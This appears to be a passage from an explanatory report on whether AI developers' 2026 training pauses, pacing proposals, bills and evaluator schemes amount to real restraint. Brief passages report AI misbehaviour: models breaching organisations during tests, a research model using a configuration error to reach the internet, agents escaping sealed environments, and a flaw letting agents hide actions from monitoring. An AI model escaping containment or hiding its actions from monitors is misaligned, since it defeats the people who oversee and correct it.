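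Anthropic described its pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Each company had its own incidents to deal with, although the timing makes it look as though one had followed the other. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in mid-August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, which means drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler admits the comparison is imperfect, since the developers had no formal agreement to slow down. A yellow flag works because it binds every driver and officials punish anyone who ignores it.

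OpenAI's next pause began around 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that, before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of its own agents try to break out of their sealed environments. It said the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet, and that it repaired the weaknesses they had used. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published three weeks after training resumed, also describes moving models in training to offline environments.

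OpenAI decided by itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in an earlier pilot review. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

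OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. But 11 days is a small part of the time it takes to develop a leading model, and OpenAI got a safer training system in return.

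Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the larger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready to sell. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. A model that exceeds its authority could embarrass its developer and bring lawsuits, so a company that cared only about money might have held it back too. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI would not release just any model, but it is less useful for predicting what the company would do with a dangerous model that behaved well in tests.

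### A delay that outsiders could not check

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. The delay did not follow an incident, so it looks more like foresight. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language article, reports that Anthropic transferred dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as alignment and security. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing, which would make up for part of the delay.

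*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that the only evidence for the dates is Anthropic's own word, since nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when training began. The delay was also less new than the headlines suggested, because Anthropic had mentioned one of "more than a month" in October, in the documents for its stock market listing. The blogger thinks the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk.

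The cost is just as hard to judge. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The delay did not affect the new versions of two models that the company had released on 9 November. However, it was holding back the general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse, which suggests it was willing to lose some sales.

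### Asking for a rule

Staff at some developers wanted limits that would bind every developer. That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that urged the American government to support an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single developer from slowing down alone. The letter did not itself stop any development. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so the letter was partly a developer's request to be restrained.

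Amodei made a more detailed request on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
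- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including a way to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the access for evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same. The essay did not halt any training, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting it. He also wrote that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to make later models safe, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other developers thought the same way in 2024, the race is weak evidence of how they would respond to a danger they believed in.

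*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication. They agreed quickly partly because the agreement committed them to very little. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had put this off while it worked on safety.

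The leaders seem to have meant at least some of what they said. Just before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. That was an unusual thing to publish in the week of the company's largest release. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, on technology companies that say one thing in public while their lobbyists do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

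A company's executive may want a rule that binds everyone while its lobbyists fight each rule that might bind the company before its competitors. Resisting a state law doesn't prove that OpenAI would disobey it, but it does make OpenAI partly responsible for the lack of a binding test.

The voluntary White House accord of 29 September came closest to a joint rule. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Musk for xAI. The accord stopped no training, but the White House body that oversees it did set one deadline, telling frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Missing this deadline would be easy to notice, but hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, so meeting it would show little about restraint.

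No Chinese company signed. Three weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said, "We can't pause", arguing that the Chinese would not. According to Fudan University's summary of a report on a possible pause mechanism, a useful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

### Bills, but no binding rule yet

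By early December, Congress had not passed a law that could provide a proper test. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, as it would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

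Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their bill is the closest in aim to the ban on long-term planning agents, though it targets systems for how powerful they are rather than how they work. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues found in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take.

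In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the law to include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to build the next one. He would also let a regulator forbid the training or deployment of models above a certain capability until their developers had adequate safeguards.

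The waiting period could be a very good test. The developer would face the same temptation with each new model and lose something valuable every time it waited. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow over time. For now it is short, and no rival has to follow it. Anthropic also exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and decides for itself which work qualifies. A researcher who asks a new model to make training more reliable could easily describe the work as either safety or capability.

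OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has a different problem with definitions. The company wants to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limit as developers prove that their safeguards work. UA.News reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity as a rough measure of a model's intelligence, but that Pachocki acknowledged that developers calculate it differently. If the limit were based on perplexity and each company calculated it in its own way, a company could adjust its method until its model passed. OpenAI also did not say what should happen to a company that broke the limit.

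### How small a forbidden training run can be

Even a clear law would be hard to enforce if nobody could detect the training it banned. Guo and colleagues estimate that R1's reinforcement learning and the preparation of some training data cost about $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for most of that time, using 512 chips for a little over eight days. The estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and the base model, whose final training run DeepSeek valued at about $5.6 million.

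Cheap imitations followed almost immediately. In January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used R1-Zero's training method to teach a small model a number puzzle for less than $30. The model learned to check and revise its own attempts. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an Alibaba model on 1,000 examples of reasoning collected from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model beat o1-preview on some competition mathematics.

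No inspector could find every training run the size of R1-Zero's. At perhaps 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, its 512 chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. A 300-megawatt site could house more than 400 such clusters, so an inspector who knew the site's location would still not know what any one cluster was doing.

But these cheap runs depended on expensive earlier work, and Pan's model was good at one puzzle. The s1 researchers did not use reinforcement learning, and copied the reasoning of a model that Google had paid to train. DeepSeek's $294,000 run needed a strong base model to achieve much. If a ban stopped the largest developers from training new frontier models, people with small budgets could still get more out of the models that are already public, but would find it much harder to go far beyond them.

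Reinforcement learning at the frontier has also become much bigger. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as pretraining, using a cluster of 200,000 chips. A government could find a cluster like that through satellite images of its enormous building, its electricity contracts or its chip supplier's sales records. There is therefore a strong case that a ban could be enforced, as long as the dangerous systems need runs of this size. A regulator doesn't have to catch every student with 16 chips if those students cannot build the systems the ban covers.

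That advantage would shrink as training became more efficient. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. R1's reinforcement learning cost about 1/340 of that. If the cost of reaching a given capability fell to a third every year, which is an assumption for illustration, a $100 million system would become as cheap as R1's reinforcement learning after

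ln(340) / ln(3) ≈ 5.3 years.

A fixed threshold could therefore gain several years, but not permanent control. The Kill Switch bill would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that preceded it, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

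### People on the inside

Outsiders can see a data centre, but they need access to a company's records to know whether it is training a forbidden planner or a permitted chatbot. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have that access, and he calls them the key to verifying any commitment about pace. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. By late November, both Anthropic and OpenAI had let some evaluators in, but thezvi thinks neither had given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property.

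Secret methods also kept outsiders from judging o1 before its release. An evaluator allowed to read safety reports but not training code could confirm that a company had followed its procedures and still miss a banned technique. And a company that can dismiss its evaluators has some control over what they find, so a fair test would need legally protected evaluators.

Employees may be the better source. Western governments learned about the Soviet programme from people who had worked in it and had to flee their country to talk. Staff at AI companies take much smaller risks. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The 1,200 signatures on the letter suggest that many others would object to a secret breach of a rule they cared about. The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers that autumn, whatever the reason for it, might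 make some of them less willing to speak.

Violations in a large company could therefore be detected fairly reliably if the law protected evaluators and whistleblowers. They would be much harder to detect in a small group of people who all wanted to break the ban, and deterring such a group would take a much larger penalty.

### How the cases compare

The table shows how the race and the other cases score against the seven conditions. Some of the scores are debatable. The race gets a "Partly" for detection because everyone could see the releases but not the training methods, and a "Yes" for temptation because developers wanted the technique from the start. The Soviet Union gets a "Partly" for belief because its leaders knew how dangerous the weapons were and wanted them for that reason.

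A fair test has to meet every condition. The race strongly tempted developers and made restraint a large sacrifice, but they had no rule to obey. The moratorium and the treaty each set a rule that people could keep or break, and they had opposite results. Nothing in AI had met all the conditions by December 2026. Anthropic's waiting period came closest in form, because the company announced the rule before the temptation arose, but waiting 14 days is a small sacrifice and no rival has to do the same.

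| Condition | Reasoning-model race, 2024–25 | DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Soviet Union and the weapons treaty | Training pauses, 2026 | Anthropic's 14-day wait | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule known in advance | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agreed definition of what is forbidden | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Belief in the danger | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
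| Real cost of obeying | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Rivals bound too | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Breaches detectable | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Enough time for temptation | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Not yet | Not yet |
| Result | Six developers adopted the technique | Apparently kept | Broken in secret | Training resumed | Too early to say | Too early to say |
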